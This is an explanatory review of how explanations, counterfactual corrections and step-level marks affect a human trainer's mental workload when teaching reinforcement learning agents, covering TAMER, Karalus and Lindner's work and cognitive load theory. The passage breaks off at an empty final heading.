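# The mental workload of training learning agents with explanations and corrections

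## What does a person do when training a learning agent?

In reinforcement learning, a program or robot, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. It acts in an environment, such as a game, a simulator or a kitchen, and the situation at a given moment is called the state. After each action, the agent receives a reward, a number that scores how well the action went. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and it learns by changing that rule to get more reward. *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field by Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024), describes the agent as choosing actions to "best maximize the discounted sum of future rewards".

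Suppose a robot on a grid of squares has to reach a door. It faces north, and the door is two squares to the west. It can turn left, turn right or move forward one square. Reaching the door earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. The best policy is to turn left and move forward twice, which takes three actions. A robot that turns right first must then turn left twice before moving forward, so it needs five. This delay matters because the reward in the definition is discounted. If each action after the first shrinks the reward by a tenth, the door is worth 0.81 by the short route and about 0.66 by the long one.

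An untrained robot has none of this information. It wanders, receiving rewards of 0, until it happens to reach the door. Even then, the single reward of 1 does not show which earlier turns helped. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. A person who objects as soon as the robot turns right gives it information that it would otherwise need many attempts to learn from the reward at the door.

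Here the person supplements a reward that already exists, but in other tasks nobody can write one down. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a household robot that must learn where its new owners keep things and which of its habits annoy them, and notes that defining a valid reward is often as hard as solving the problem itself. *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (Lindner and El-Assady, 2022) gives autonomous driving as another example. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers of language models cannot state precisely what people want from an answer, so they collect people's preferences as a stand-in.

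A person's reward differs from a programmed one, however. *Power to the People*, by Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, describes experiments in which people taught a simulated frog to find its way to water. They gave more positive than negative rewards, and many agents that added up reward over the long term learned to avoid the water, because reaching it ended the episode and the positive rewards. Designers therefore have to decide what a trainer's "good" means before an agent can learn from it.

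The trainer watches the agent act, judges what it did, and enters that judgement in a form the interface accepts, such as a key press, a slider setting or a spoken sentence. The agent updates its policy and acts again, and the trainer repeats the process. Depending on the system, the trainer either chooses when to give feedback or responds to prompts from the agent or the software.

### Kinds of feedback

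The shortest objection to the robot's right turn is "no". A trainer could also say a good deal more about the same mistake.

| Kind of feedback | What the trainer says or does | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Simple feedback | "No." | −1 for turning right here |
| Preference comparison | Watches two clips and picks the one where the robot turns left | The first clip ranks above the second |
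| Counterfactual action | "Turn left instead." | −1 for turning right here, +1 for turning left here |
| Counterfactual state | "Turning right would be good if the door were there." | −1 for turning right here, +1 for turning right with the door on that side |
| Step-level explanation | Picks the better clip and marks the wrong turn in the other | The ranking, plus a 0 or 1 for every step |
| Demonstration | Steers the robot left, then forward twice | Three pairs of state and action to copy |

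Simple feedback rules out one action in one state, but the robot still has to learn whether it should have turned left or gone straight ahead.

The two counterfactual messages come from Karalus and Lindner (2021), in *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations*, who added them to TAMER, a method that trains an agent on approval and disapproval alone. A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. Karalus and Lindner let the trainer attach one to a negative judgement, naming a different action or situation that would have earned approval. A counterfactual action resembles advice, but advice comes before the agent acts, while a counterfactual action comes afterwards and contrasts what the agent did with what it should have done. A counterfactual state describes an imagined situation, such as a door on the right when the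 door is actually elsewhere, and is useful in tasks where the goal moves. Karalus and Lindner's grid world put the goal in a random place in each episode, so a remark about a door on the right could help the agent a few attempts later.

A preference comparison works differently, because the trainer judges a stretch of behaviour and never has to put a number on it. The software has to work back from choices to rewards. Karalus (2024), in *Tell me why*, uses the standard formula for this, the Bradley–Terry model. A reward model, which is a neural network, estimates a reward for each step. Write R(A) for the sum of those estimates over clip A, and R(B) for the sum over clip B. The model's predicted probability that the trainer prefers A is then

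P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)).

If the estimated rewards add up to 1 for the clip with the left turn and 0 for the clip with the right turn, the predicted probability that the trainer chooses the left turn is about 0.73. Training adjusts the estimates until the predictions fit the trainer's choices, and the agent then learns its policy from the estimated rewards.

The formula uses only the sum of the rewards in each clip. Many ways of spreading reward over the steps give the same sum, so a choice between two clips doesn't show which step decided it. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point about preference comparisons in general. Step-level explanations address this problem. In Karalus's version, the trainer picks the better clip and marks the steps in either clip that mattered for the choice. If the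 worse clip runs right turn, forward, forward, the trainer might mark only the first step. The mark directs the learning towards the turn and away from the later forward steps, but it doesn't specify what the agent should do instead.

In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling*, the trainer records a preference and also ticks reasons for it from a fixed list. For the grid robot, the list might include "took the shorter way" and "stayed clear of the wall". The reward model then learns to predict the reasons as well as the preference.

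In a demonstration, the trainer performs the task instead of judging the agent. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026) compares three ways of demonstrating a task to a physical robot: guiding it by hand, using a joystick, and gesturing. Lindner and El-Assady call demonstrations and corrections instructive because they show the agent what to do, and call ratings and comparisons evaluative because they show only how well it is doing. A counterfactual action is both. Metz and colleagues add a type that is not in the table, descriptive feedback, which covers general rules such as "face the door before you move" that need not refer to anything the robot has just done.

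### Mental workload

Mental workload is the share of a person's limited attention and working memory that a task takes up. Working memory holds a small amount of information while a person uses it, such as the position of the door while they imagine the robot facing another way. *Dual Frequency Head Maps*, a paper on tracking workload continuously, quotes an older definition by Eggemeier and colleagues, who describe workload as the portion of a person's processing capacity "that is actually required to meet system demands".

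Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022), in *Human Mental Workload*, surveyed the literature and found no universally accepted definition of mental workload. Rey-Becerra, Tegtmeier and colleagues (2026), in *German version of subjective methods for measuring activation, mental workload, and attention*, put the number of published definitions at over 60. Most of them share the idea of a demand on a limited capacity, so the workload of giving a message depends on the trainer as well as the message. "Turn left instead" may take up very little of an experienced trainer's capacity but a good part of a beginner's, particularly when the robot faces the beginner and its left is the beginner's right.

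Time is easy to confuse with workload. A trainer can watch the robot for an hour and press a key whenever it hits a wall while giving the task little attention, but working out where the door would have to be for a right turn to be correct may take five seconds of full concentration. Metz and colleagues group cognitive effort and time under "ease" and remark that the two typically go together. That is a reasonable rule of thumb, but a researcher who records only time will miss the exceptions. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a study of assistive robots for people with paralysis, measured total time and perceived workload separately.

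A trainer can also become more frustrated while doing less mental work. Amershi and colleagues describe an experiment by Cakmak and colleagues in which a robot constantly asked its teacher questions. People found the questions annoying, and some reported that they came to "turn their brain off". Workload scores can hide this difference because they often include frustration. It is one of the six scales in the NASA-TLX, a common workload questionnaire. *How Should We Teach Robots?* combines ratings of mental demand, physical demand, effort, frustration and satisfaction with performance into one score. A higher total might come from harder thinking or from using a joystick that sticks.

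Fatigue builds up over a session, and both too much workload and too little can cause it. Rey-Becerra and colleagues distinguish active fatigue, which may follow when demands exceed a person's capacity, from passive fatigue, which may follow monotony. A trainer who has pressed "good" and "bad" for two hours may have passive fatigue, so tiredness is weak evidence that each message was hard to give. Because fatigue takes time to build up, a trainer who isn't tired after ten minutes may still have found the messages hard to give.

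Willingness to teach is different from mental workload, because people often choose to do demanding things. Longo and colleagues review a theory that people keep up their effort at a difficult task when success matters to them, and give up sooner when it does not. Someone whose kitchen robot keeps putting the knives in the wrong drawer may gladly explain the mistake at length and still find the explaining hard work. A person may also skip an easy question out of boredom. In the questionnaires for *How Should We Teach Robots?*, participants rated the mental demand of each teaching method and answered a separate question about whether they would use it again.

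### Who the trainers are

Trainers today include robot users, research participants, and annotators whom companies pay to judge the output of language models. An annotator's whole job is to give feedback. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, however, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) point out that feedback is a second task for someone who works alongside a robot. They reviewed 20 robot studies from 2020 to 2025 that used feedback from real people. Ten were pilots with fewer than 25 participants, and the larger studies did not recruit people representative of the robots' intended users. Only five of the 20 studies measured cognitive load.

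Programs now do part of this work. According to *Lecture 7* of Lambert's 2026 course, AI feedback has become the default in language-model training, although the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Lambert puts the cost of a preference at under a cent from an AI and an estimated one to ten dollars or more from a person.

Research on richer feedback also uses programs as simulated trainers, which stand in for people during experiments. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses an expert model that can already do the task to generate six kinds of feedback, from ratings to descriptions. Karalus and Lindner did much the same for their counterfactuals, training a program to solve each task and then using it to comment on the learner. Such a program can produce "turn left instead" as easily as "no", and does so without fatigue. Karalus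 and Lindner acknowledge that counterfactual feedback could add to a person's mental workload, and that their evaluation did not take this into account.

A human trainer might need fewer messages to get the robot to the door if each one contained more information, but might also have to think harder about each. Does a message that teaches the robot more take more mental effort to give, and does using such messages raise or lower the total effort of training?

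## How much training does richer feedback save?

The main evidence that explanations save training comes from two methods, one by Karalus and Lindner and one by Karalus alone. The older method adds counterfactual feedback to TAMER, which learns from plain "good" or "bad" feedback.

### How an agent learns from approval alone

Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, proposed that an agent should learn to predict its trainer. The agent builds up a function H(s, a), which estimates the feedback the trainer would give for action a in state s, and takes whichever action has the highest estimate. The environment's own reward plays no part. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, set out the procedure in full. At every time step the agent does the following:

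1. It checks whether the trainer has given any feedback, h, since the last step.
2. If so, it subtracts its own prediction, H(s, a), from h. The difference is the error.
3. It adjusts H to make that error smaller.
4. It observes the new state, works out H for every action it could take there, and takes the action with the highest value.

If the trainer has been silent, the agent skips steps 2 and 3, because silence may only mean that the trainer has looked away.

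A TAMER agent never adds up future rewards. Knox and Stone assume that an attentive trainer thinks about the consequences of an action before calling it bad, so "bad" can serve as a label for the action itself. Learning H is then ordinary supervised learning, in which a program fits a function to labelled examples, and most of the credit assignment problem goes away. Because the agent keeps no running total of rewards, it also avoids the problem with the simulated frog that stayed out of the water to keep collecting praise. The agent doesn't need to experiment on purpose either. If it keeps turning right, the trainer keeps objecting, the estimate for turning right falls below the estimate for another action, and the agent tries that action instead.

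Feedback is harder to match to actions in fast tasks. In Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge single actions. Knox and Stone therefore spread the feedback from each key press over the actions of the preceding 0.2 to 0.6 seconds.

Knox and Stone tested TAMER with nine people, who trained agents to play Tetris. By the third game, the agents cleared about 66 lines per game. Knox and Stone's conventional reinforcement learner reached about 30 after hundreds of games. The trainers' advantage was in the early games. Other programs eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they needed thousands of games to get there.

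*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the simple linear function with a neural network so that the agent could learn from screen images. Fifteen minutes of feedback produced an agent that outscored human players at the Atari game Bowling. To speed up learning, the program stored the feedback from each key press and trained on it repeatedly, which took no extra effort from the trainer.

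### Adding "turn left instead"

*Accelerating the Convergence of Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning with Counterfactual Explanations* (Karalus and Lindner, 2021) keeps TAMER's loop but lets the trainer give more feedback. In TAMER, the trainer returns a number f, either +1 or −1. In the extension, a trainer who returns −1 may also give a counterfactual judgement, state and action, written ⟨f′, s′, a′⟩. f′ is always +1 because the trainer only describes alternatives that would have been better. For a counterfactual action, s′ is the real state and a′ is the better action. For a counterfactual state, a′ is the action the agent took and s′ is a state in which that action would have been right.

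The 2021 version updated H twice, once for the counterfactual and once for the real judgement. A 2022 revision used a single loss, the quantity that training minimizes, with three parts: the error on the real judgement, the error on the counterfactual, and a term based on cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. This term pushes the fact and the counterfactual apart, which makes the network less likely to treat "turn right" and "turn left" as nearly the same.

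Suppose the grid robot is again facing north with the door to the west, and it keeps a separate estimate, H, for each action in each state, starting at 0. The robot turns right and the trainer objects, which counts as −1. The linear version of TAMER adds the error times a step size, here 0.5, to the old estimate. The error is −1 − 0 = −1, so H for turning right becomes 0 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5. If the trainer adds "turn left instead", the error for turning left is +1 − 0 = 1, and H for turning left becomes +0.5.

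| What the trainer says | H(left) | H(right) | H(forward) | Robot's next choice in this state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | 0 | 0 | Any of the three |
| "No." | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | Left or forward |
| "No. Turn left instead." | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | Left |
| "No. Right would be good if the door were there." | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | Left or forward |

The counterfactual state also raises an estimate to +0.5, but for turning right in the imagined situation, and the robot gains nothing from it until it gets there. (The cosine term has no work to do in this example, because separate estimates cannot drag one another up or down. In a neural network, many actions share the same weights.)

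A rough calculation based on the example shows that counterfactual actions save more messages when the robot has more actions to choose from. Suppose a state offers n actions, only one of them is right, and the robot picks at random among those with the highest estimate. With simple feedback, the trainer objects (n − 1)/2 times on average before the robot finds the right action. With counterfactual actions, the trainer objects at most once, and (n − 1)/n times on average. For the grid robot's three actions, the averages are 1 objection with simple feedback and 0.67 with counterfactual actions. For ten actions, they are 4.5 and 0.9. For two actions, they are the same, since "not left" already means "right". Karalus and Lindner likewise expected the benefit to grow with the number of states or actions.

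They also expected it to be largest early in training, and took their reason from a standard result, the performance difference lemma:

V(π\*) − V(π) = Σₛ π\*(s) Σₐ [π\*(a|s) − π(a|s)] Q(s, a).

The left side is how much more reward an expert policy π\* collects than the agent's policy π. On the right, π\*(s) measures how often the expert visits state s, the bracket is how much more often the expert would choose action a there than the agent would, and Q(s, a) is the long-run value of that action under the agent's current policy. Mistakes therefore matter most in the states an expert would visit often. An untrained agent rarely reaches those states, so it gets little feedback about them, and without that feedback it does not learn to reach them. A better-off counterfactual can break this cycle because it comes directly from the expert's policy. Later in training, the two policies differ less,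 and the trainer has fewer mistakes to comment on.

This argument motivates the method but doesn't prove that it works. Karalus and Lindner substitute H for Q, although H predicts an immediate judgement and Q measures long-run value. The lemma also gives most weight to states that the expert visits, whereas a counterfactual action concerns whatever state the learner has reached by mistake. In their simulations, the counterfactual states came from the expert's stored experience. From the lemma alone, one might expect counterfactual states to help at least as much as counterfactual actions, but they helped less in the experiments.

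### What the experiments found

Karalus and Lindner's simulated trainer compared the learner's action with the one it would have taken itself, and returned +1 if they matched and −1 otherwise. It gave its own action as the counterfactual action. It found a counterfactual state by searching its stored experience for a situation in which the learner's action would have been correct.

The revised paper used three small tasks: CartPole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) and MiniGrid (finding a goal in a grid of squares). Each method ran with 25 random seeds, which vary chance elements such as the agent's initial settings. The measure was the optimality gap, the average distance between the agent's score and a target score during training. If the target is 1 and an agent scores 0.2, 0.6 and 1 at three checkpoints, its gap is (0.8 + 0.4 + 0)/3 = 0.4. An agent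 that scores 0.6, 1 and 1 ends at the same score but reaches it sooner, so its gap is smaller, about 0.13.

Counterfactual actions gave the smallest gap and clearly beat plain TAMER. Counterfactual states also helped overall, though they performed poorly in some environments. Karalus and Lindner suggest that a counterfactual action is more immediately useful because the agent already knows how to reach the state in question. The worked example is consistent with this.

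They then made the trainer less perfect. When it gave feedback less often, the pattern stayed broadly the same, although performance fell more on some tasks than on others. When they lowered feedback quality to 0.75, so that about a quarter of the trainer's judgements rested on a random choice, counterfactual actions still beat plain TAMER, but counterfactual states did worse than it. There are far more possible states than actions, so a randomly chosen state is likely to be a worse guide than a randomly chosen action. The paper's summary that counterfactuals increased learning "in every condition" fits counterfactual actions better than counterfactual states.

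Two controls tested whether the content of the counterfactual mattered. In one, the trainer described a worse alternative instead of a better one. The agent learned faster than with plain TAMER, but more slowly than when the trainer described a better alternative. In the other, the trainer supplied a correct but unrelated state-action pair, to check whether the agent was just benefiting from extra examples. This helped less than the counterfactuals did. However, Karalus and Lindner switched off the cosine term for the unrelated pairs because these had no real contrast to emphasise. Some of the counterfactuals' advantage may therefore have come from the different learning rule rather than from their content.

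The optimality gap combines how fast and how far the agent improves, and it can't be converted into a number of messages or minutes saved. Karalus and Lindner conclude that the agent needs fewer steps in the environment and hence fewer interactions with the trainer. That seems right for counterfactual actions in these tasks, but the results show the direction of the saving more than its size.

### Marking the steps that mattered

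In 2024, Karalus moved from feedback on single actions to preference comparisons, with the trainer also marking the steps that mattered. These marks are difficult to use because they need something to correct, and a reward model produces rewards, not marks.

Karalus's solution was to extract an explanation from the reward model and compare it with the trainer's. For each step in a clip, the software calculates how strongly the predicted reward would respond to a small change in the state or action at that step. It averages this sensitivity over 16 slightly disturbed copies of the clip and condenses it into one number per step. Where the trainer marked a step, training pushes the number up, and elsewhere it pushes the number down. If the trainer marked only the wrong turn in "right, forward, forward", a model whose reward depends mainly on the forward steps incurs a penalty, even if it ranks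 the two clips correctly. The total loss is

L = L(preference) + 0.25 × L(marks) + 0.23 × L(sparsity).

The sparsity term keeps the model's explanations short, on the assumption that most human explanations pick out only a few steps.

Karalus tested the method on Walker, HalfCheetah and Hopper, three simulated robots from a common benchmark. Each agent trained for two million steps with a budget of 700 comparisons between clips of up to 50 steps, and each condition had ten runs. The simulated trainer preferred whichever clip earned more of the true reward. A program produced the trainer's marks by calculating which steps had most influenced an already trained policy.

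With a perfect trainer, average scores were higher with marks than without them on all three robots, but the confidence intervals overlapped for Walker and HalfCheetah, and Karalus claims a conclusive gain only for Hopper. Agents with and without marks eventually reached the same reward, so any benefit was in how fast they learned. Karalus also tested trainers with five standard patterns of faulty judgement, and marks reduced the optimality gap by a clear margin in several cases.

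Karalus tuned most settings only for the older method, which if anything put the new one at a disadvantage. But only the new method had a sparsity term, which requires no work from the trainer and may account for part of the gain in Hopper. The simulated marks may also have been unusually easy to learn from, because both the marks and the reward model's explanation came from sensitivity calculations on neural networks. A person's idea of which moment mattered may not resemble either.

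### What a simulated trainer leaves out

Two clips of 50 steps contain 100 steps, so a complete set of marks for 700 comparisons has up to 70,000 entries. A person would not consider each one separately and would probably mark a stretch of video at a time, but they would still have to find the stretch. The results leave out this work, since a simulated trainer produced the marks and a comparison with marks counts as one comparison, just like a comparison without them.

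The same holds for a correction such as "turn left instead". Fewer interactions reduce the trainer's total work only if the extra effort per interaction doesn't cancel out the saving, and neither experiment could measure that effort. Karalus and Lindner expect the extra load to vary with the task and the means of giving feedback, so researchers have to evaluate it "on a case-by-case basis". To temper the concern, they cite two earlier studies for the view that people often want to add explanations anyway. Karalus is firmer in the later paper, writing that marking steps "does, of course, require more mental effort" than stating a preference. Karalus weighs this against the smaller number of interactions and again calls for case-by-case evaluation, adding that the answer also depends on the learning algorithm and the trainers' expertise.

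The case-by-case claim originates here, at least for these methods. It is a reasonable conjecture, but neither paper has data on how workload varies with any of the factors named.

Karalus and Lindner point out that collecting feedback from people is expensive, and that a study with only a few participants can mislead by chance. Karalus argues that many simulated runs are more useful to researchers than a small human study that could not establish the gain with statistical confidence. This argument has some merit, because reinforcement learning varies a great deal from run to run, and even ten runs per condition left the results for two of the three robots inconclusive. Learning algorithms are also easier to compare when the trainer behaves identically each time.

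But running more seeds only tests whether the gain would recur if the same program trained the agent again from a different start. It doesn't measure how the gain would vary from one person to another, and with TAMER that variation was considerable. Nineteen people trained Mountain Car agents for Knox and Stone. The agents of the five best trainers consistently outperformed the conventional learners, while those of the five worst did somewhat worse than a conventional learner tuned for long-run performance.

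Karalus and Lindner consider their imperfect trainer "realistic enough" for the results to carry over to practice. But its errors, unlike a person's, occur at random. Each error also makes both "no" and "turn left instead" wrong, whereas people can easily get one right and the other wrong.

Knox and Stone noted in 2009 that a trainer sometimes knows that the agent did badly but not exactly why, which makes advice much harder to give than approval or disapproval. A more realistic simulation would need separate error rates for the judgement and the explanation.

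The simulated trainer also attaches each counterfactual to the exact state it concerns. But a person who says "turn left instead" to an agent that acts several times a second will finish the sentence many states later, so the software has to work out which state the person meant.

Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, give a longer list of what simulated feedback omits, including fatigue, distraction, misunderstanding and the relative difficulty of different kinds of feedback. They object in particular to comparing methods by the number of labels each needs to reach a given performance, which "is not a fair comparison" because labels may be harder to give with one method than with another. They recommend measuring labelling time as well.

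However, tests with simulated trainers can underestimate how well agents learn. Kaufmann and colleagues also report an earlier experiment in which agents sometimes learned better from people than from a program that knew the true reward, probably because people gave credit for progress towards the goal as well as for reaching it. Simulated tests also don't measure the trainer's effort.

### Who gave the feedback in newer studies

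Simulated trainers remain common. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* compared six kinds of feedback in ten environments, and descriptions of the form "situations like these are good" generally produced the best agents. The software generated 10,000 items of each kind, but equal numbers of items don't represent equal work for a person, who might rate 10,000 short clips in a few weeks but would need far longer to demonstrate an improved version of each. The paper calls for studies with people to establish realistic error levels for each kind.

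*Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) simulated trainers who made mistakes, gave too little weight to the end of a clip, or gave too little weight to its beginning. Each of these flaws in judgement lowered performance, but none of them represents the effort of judging.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, also used synthetic feedback, but their results suggest that richer feedback can teach a model something that more preferences alone might not. A simulated robot arm had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube always had the same colour within each task, so the reward model could rank every pair correctly by colour alone. Some models also received the reason "the cube is larger" with each preference. Hwang and colleagues then swapped the colours.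 On the task of picking up a cube, a model trained on preferences from that task alone ranked 54% of the new pairs correctly, and one trained on preferences from two tasks ranked 60% correctly. With reasons, the figure rose to 82%.

When Hwang and colleagues increased the number of comparisons from 200 to 2,000 per task, the models without reasons improved only marginally, whereas the model with reasons reached 91% accuracy. In such a case, a reason is not equivalent to some number of extra preferences, because the preferences leave open whether size or colour mattered. The trainer may not need to explain every choice, since accuracy was still 78% when only a quarter of the pairs had reasons. The reasons in the study were always correct, and the cube tasks allowed only one, but Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be "noisy or costly to obtain".

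*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* had people annotate 350 comparisons and tick their reasons from a list. The robot had to drive to a goal without hitting obstacles. The study also tried regularisation, which discourages the reward model from predicting very large rewards or rewards that jump suddenly between steps. Three annotators then judged the resulting behaviour without knowing which method had produced it. The table gives results for two settings of the weight that the robot placed on the learned human reward.

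| Reward model trained on | Success, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 | Annotators' approval, weight 0.1 | Annotators' approval, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 67% | 65% | 33% | 23% |
| Preferences and reasons | 73% | 68% | 65% | 67% |
| Preferences with regularisation | 75% | 82% | 68% | 82% |
| Preferences and reasons with regularisation | 78% | 73% | 67% | 80% |

Adding reasons clearly helped a reward model trained without regularisation. Regularisation alone helped at least as much, though, and required no extra work from the annotators. With regularisation, adding reasons raised the success rate at one weight and lowered it at the other. A better learning algorithm may therefore provide some of the savings that seem to come from richer feedback, as with the stored key presses in Deep TAMER. A fair test would compare explanations with the best use of simple feedback.

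Some researchers have tried to make richer feedback less demanding to give. *CueLearner* (2025) uses relative feedback, which corrects the agent without naming the best action, and argues that this takes less effort from the trainer than advice or a demonstration. This is plausible, since a trainer can often see that a robot should keep further from the wall without knowing the ideal path.

Other studies combine simulation with human testing. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024) used simulated trainers for repeated runs and also tested its methods with people. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), people gave corrective demonstrations to a real robot arm. Here the robot gave the explanation, telling the trainer which feature of the task it was unsure about, and the study aimed to test whether this would lower the cognitive load of correcting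 the robot.

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) held the trainer's time constant instead of the number of labels. Ten people with experience of reinforcement learning used two interfaces, one that showed pairs of behaviours and one that let them explore and compare whole groups. They had seven three-minute rounds of feedback (21 minutes) with each. Nine of the ten gave more preferences with the group interface, and it produced the four best policies. Longer sessions can't explain the gain because the time was fixed, but trainers could have had to think harder during each minute.

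## What extra thinking does an explanation or correction require?

A trainer who says "no" to the grid robot's right turn has to see the turn and recognise that the door lies the other way. A trainer who adds "turn left instead" also has to choose a better action. These steps show where a richer message could take more thought, but not how much more. A trainer who knows the task well may skip some of them.

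### From watching to answering

Giving feedback can involve seven operations:

1. Watch what the agent does.
2. Judge whether it was good.
3. Find the fault, meaning the step or the feature of the situation that made it bad.
4. Imagine an alternative.
5. Check that the alternative would have been better.
6. Express the message through the interface.
7. Catch up with the agent, which may have moved on.

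| Kind of feedback | Judge | Find the fault | Imagine and check | Express |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple feedback | One action | – | – | Press one of two keys |
| Preference comparison | Two clips against each other | – | – | Pick a clip |
| Counterfactual action | One action | – | Another action in the same situation | Name the action |
| Counterfactual state | One action | What made the action wrong here | Another situation in which the action would be right | Describe or draw the situation |
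| Step-level explanation | Two clips against each other | The steps that decided the choice | – | Mark the steps |
| Demonstration | – | – | A whole route to the goal | Steer the robot |

If the agent doesn't wait for a correction, the trainer has to keep the faulty action in mind while giving it, then catch up with the agent. Trainers don't have this problem when they work from recorded clips.

The dashes show operations that a message doesn't require, though a trainer may carry them out anyway. For example, a trainer choosing between two clips may decide by spotting the wrong turn in one of them. Marking that turn then takes little extra thought. A trainer who chose on a general impression has to go back through both clips to find it.

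Finding a counterfactual state usually takes more search than finding a counterfactual action. The grid robot has three actions, so only two remain once the trainer has rejected the right turn. On a five-by-five board, however, there are 25 × 4 × 24 = 2,400 possible states, each consisting of the robot's square, its heading and the door's square.

Most trainers would keep the robot where it is and move only the door, and none would go through all 2,400 situations. If the robot is in the middle of the board facing north, the door could be on any of 24 squares, and turning right is the single best first move for six of them. Finding one of the six is fairly easy, but a trainer can still make a mistake when checking a square. If the imagined door is one square ahead and one to the right, the robot should move forward before it turns, so "turning right would be good if the door were there" is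 false. Checking is harder in tasks with more variables. In LunarLander, to say when firing a particular engine would have been right, a trainer has to imagine a position, a speed and a tilt that go together.

Expressing the message also takes work. A trainer can communicate "left" with one word or key press, but has to describe a situation. Karalus and Lindner suggest letting trainers drag objects around on a picture of the grid, or having software extract the counterfactual from ordinary speech.

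### Limits on working memory

*Advancing the study of solving linear equations with negative pronumerals*, a paper on mathematics teaching, cites two well-known estimates of how many units of information a person can keep in mind at once, about seven (Miller) and about four (Cowan). Familiar material takes up less room because a person can handle a learned pattern, called a schema, as a single unit.

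Cognitive load theory, which John Sweller developed to improve teaching, builds on these limits. *From Cognitive Load Theory to Collaborative Cognitive Load Theory* describes two types of load that add up in working memory. Intrinsic load comes from the material, and extraneous load comes from the way someone presents it. According to *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials*, intrinsic load rises with the number of elements a person must process together because they are logically related. That number also depends on the person's expertise.

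To give a plain "no", the trainer has to relate the robot's heading, the door's position and the turn. A counterfactual state adds a fourth element, an imagined door, which the trainer must keep apart from the real one. Four elements is already Cowan's limit. The count is rough, since an experienced trainer may see "door on the left" as one unit, while a beginner has to work it out from the heading and the map.

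Now suppose the interface accepts an imagined door only as a row and column number. The trainer has to convert a place on the screen into coordinates while remembering why the door should be there. This load is extraneous because the correction is the same as before. Letting the trainer drag the door into place would remove most of the load. *Cognitive Load Measurement Methods for Usability Testing* applies the same division to software, and treats intrinsic load as fixed unless someone redesigns the software itself or the user learns more about it.

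Although the theory is about learners and a trainer is a teacher, the limits on working memory should apply to both. But the theory can't show whether two particular messages differ enough for a trainer to notice.

### Imagining a different outcome

Research on counterfactual thought is closer to what the trainer does. In the review *Counterfactual Thought*, Byrne (2016) describes people as maintaining two representations, one of what happened and one of the imagined alternative, and comparing them. Because working memory is limited, they keep both sparse. Byrne concludes that counterfactual explanations take more cognitive effort than causal ones. She also reports that people reflecting on a past event offer about twice as many causal explanations ("I didn't meet anyone because I stayed at home") as counterfactual ones ("if I had gone to the party, I would have met someone").

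However, how often people have a thought is weak evidence of how hard it is to produce, and Byrne also describes counterfactual thinking as mainly automatic and unconscious. An everyday "if only" may take almost no effort. But a trainer's counterfactual must be correct and specific enough for a program to use, and the trainer may have to produce one after every mistake.

Causal and counterfactual explanations of the same event can also cite different factors. In one of Byrne's examples, a drunk driver crashes into Mr Jones, who is driving home by an unusual route. People name the drunk driver as the cause, but they tend to say "if only Mr Jones had taken his usual route". If a kitchen robot drops a plate on a wet floor, its owner might likewise blame the robot's grip but wish that somebody had mopped up the water. Users of a training interface may therefore answer differently when asked which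 step was the mistake than when asked what should have been different.

Karalus and Lindner ask only for better alternatives, partly because, they say, most people find it easier to envision a world "better-off" than one "worse-off". Neither of the two studies they cite quite shows this.

In Markman, McMullen and Elizaga (2008), *Counterfactual thinking, persistence, and performance*, 87 students solved word puzzles and then imagined having done better or worse. The experiment tested how these thoughts affected persistence and performance on a second set of puzzles, not how easily students came up with them. However, the researchers discarded the data of seven students who were asked to imagine a worse result but imagined a better one instead or as well, and they reported no such exclusions among students asked to imagine a better result. This difference is consistent with Karalus and Lindner's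 assumption.

In *How far to the road not taken?*, Rim and Summerville (2014) tested ease more directly by asking people to list ways small mishaps, such as a tooth cavity, could have turned out better or worse, and counting the answers. Across two experiments, with 80 and 111 people in the analysis, neither direction produced more answers overall, and people reported the same effort for both. Rim and Summerville conclude that people find the two "comparably easy" when asked for them. In a third experiment, 70 people could imagine whatever they liked, and they leaned towards better outcomes. People therefore seem to prefer imagining better outcomes, even though they don't find them easier to construct on request.

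The details are also hard to apply to training. People listed more ways a mishap could have turned out worse when they imagined it happening yesterday than when they imagined it happening a year ago. They leaned more towards ways it could have turned out better when the mishap was someone else's. An agent's mistake is both recent and someone else's, so the two findings point in opposite directions.

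After saying "no", a trainer chooses whether to describe a better action or add nothing. The comparison between describing better and worse actions is irrelevant to that choice.

### When people wrote counterfactual cases

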